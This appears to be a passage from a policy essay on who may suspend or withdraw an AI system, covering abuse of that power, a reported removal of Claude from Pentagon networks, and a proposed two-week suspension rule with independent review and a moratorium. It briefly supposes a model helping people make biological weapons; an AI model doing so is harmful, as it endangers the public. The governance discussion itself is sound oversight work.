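**People can abuse the power to withdraw an AI system.** A minister who wanted to delay payments until after an election could suspend the claims system and blame a technical fault. A developer could cut off a customer that had criticised it and cite safety. The government removed Claude from the Pentagon's networks because of a dispute over permitted uses, and judges in separate cases disagreed about whether the accompanying blacklisting was lawful.

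Separating the power to suspend a system from the power to keep it suspended would help. A senior official could suspend a system at once but would have to publish the reasons, and the suspension would end after two weeks unless an independent body confirmed it. That seems right for a claims system, where a long interruption seriously harms people who need the money. It would be a bad rule for a model that was helping people make biological weapons, because the model would return to use if the independent body took too long to decide. For such cases, O'Brien and colleagues include a moratorium, which keeps the model off until an independent review approves its return.
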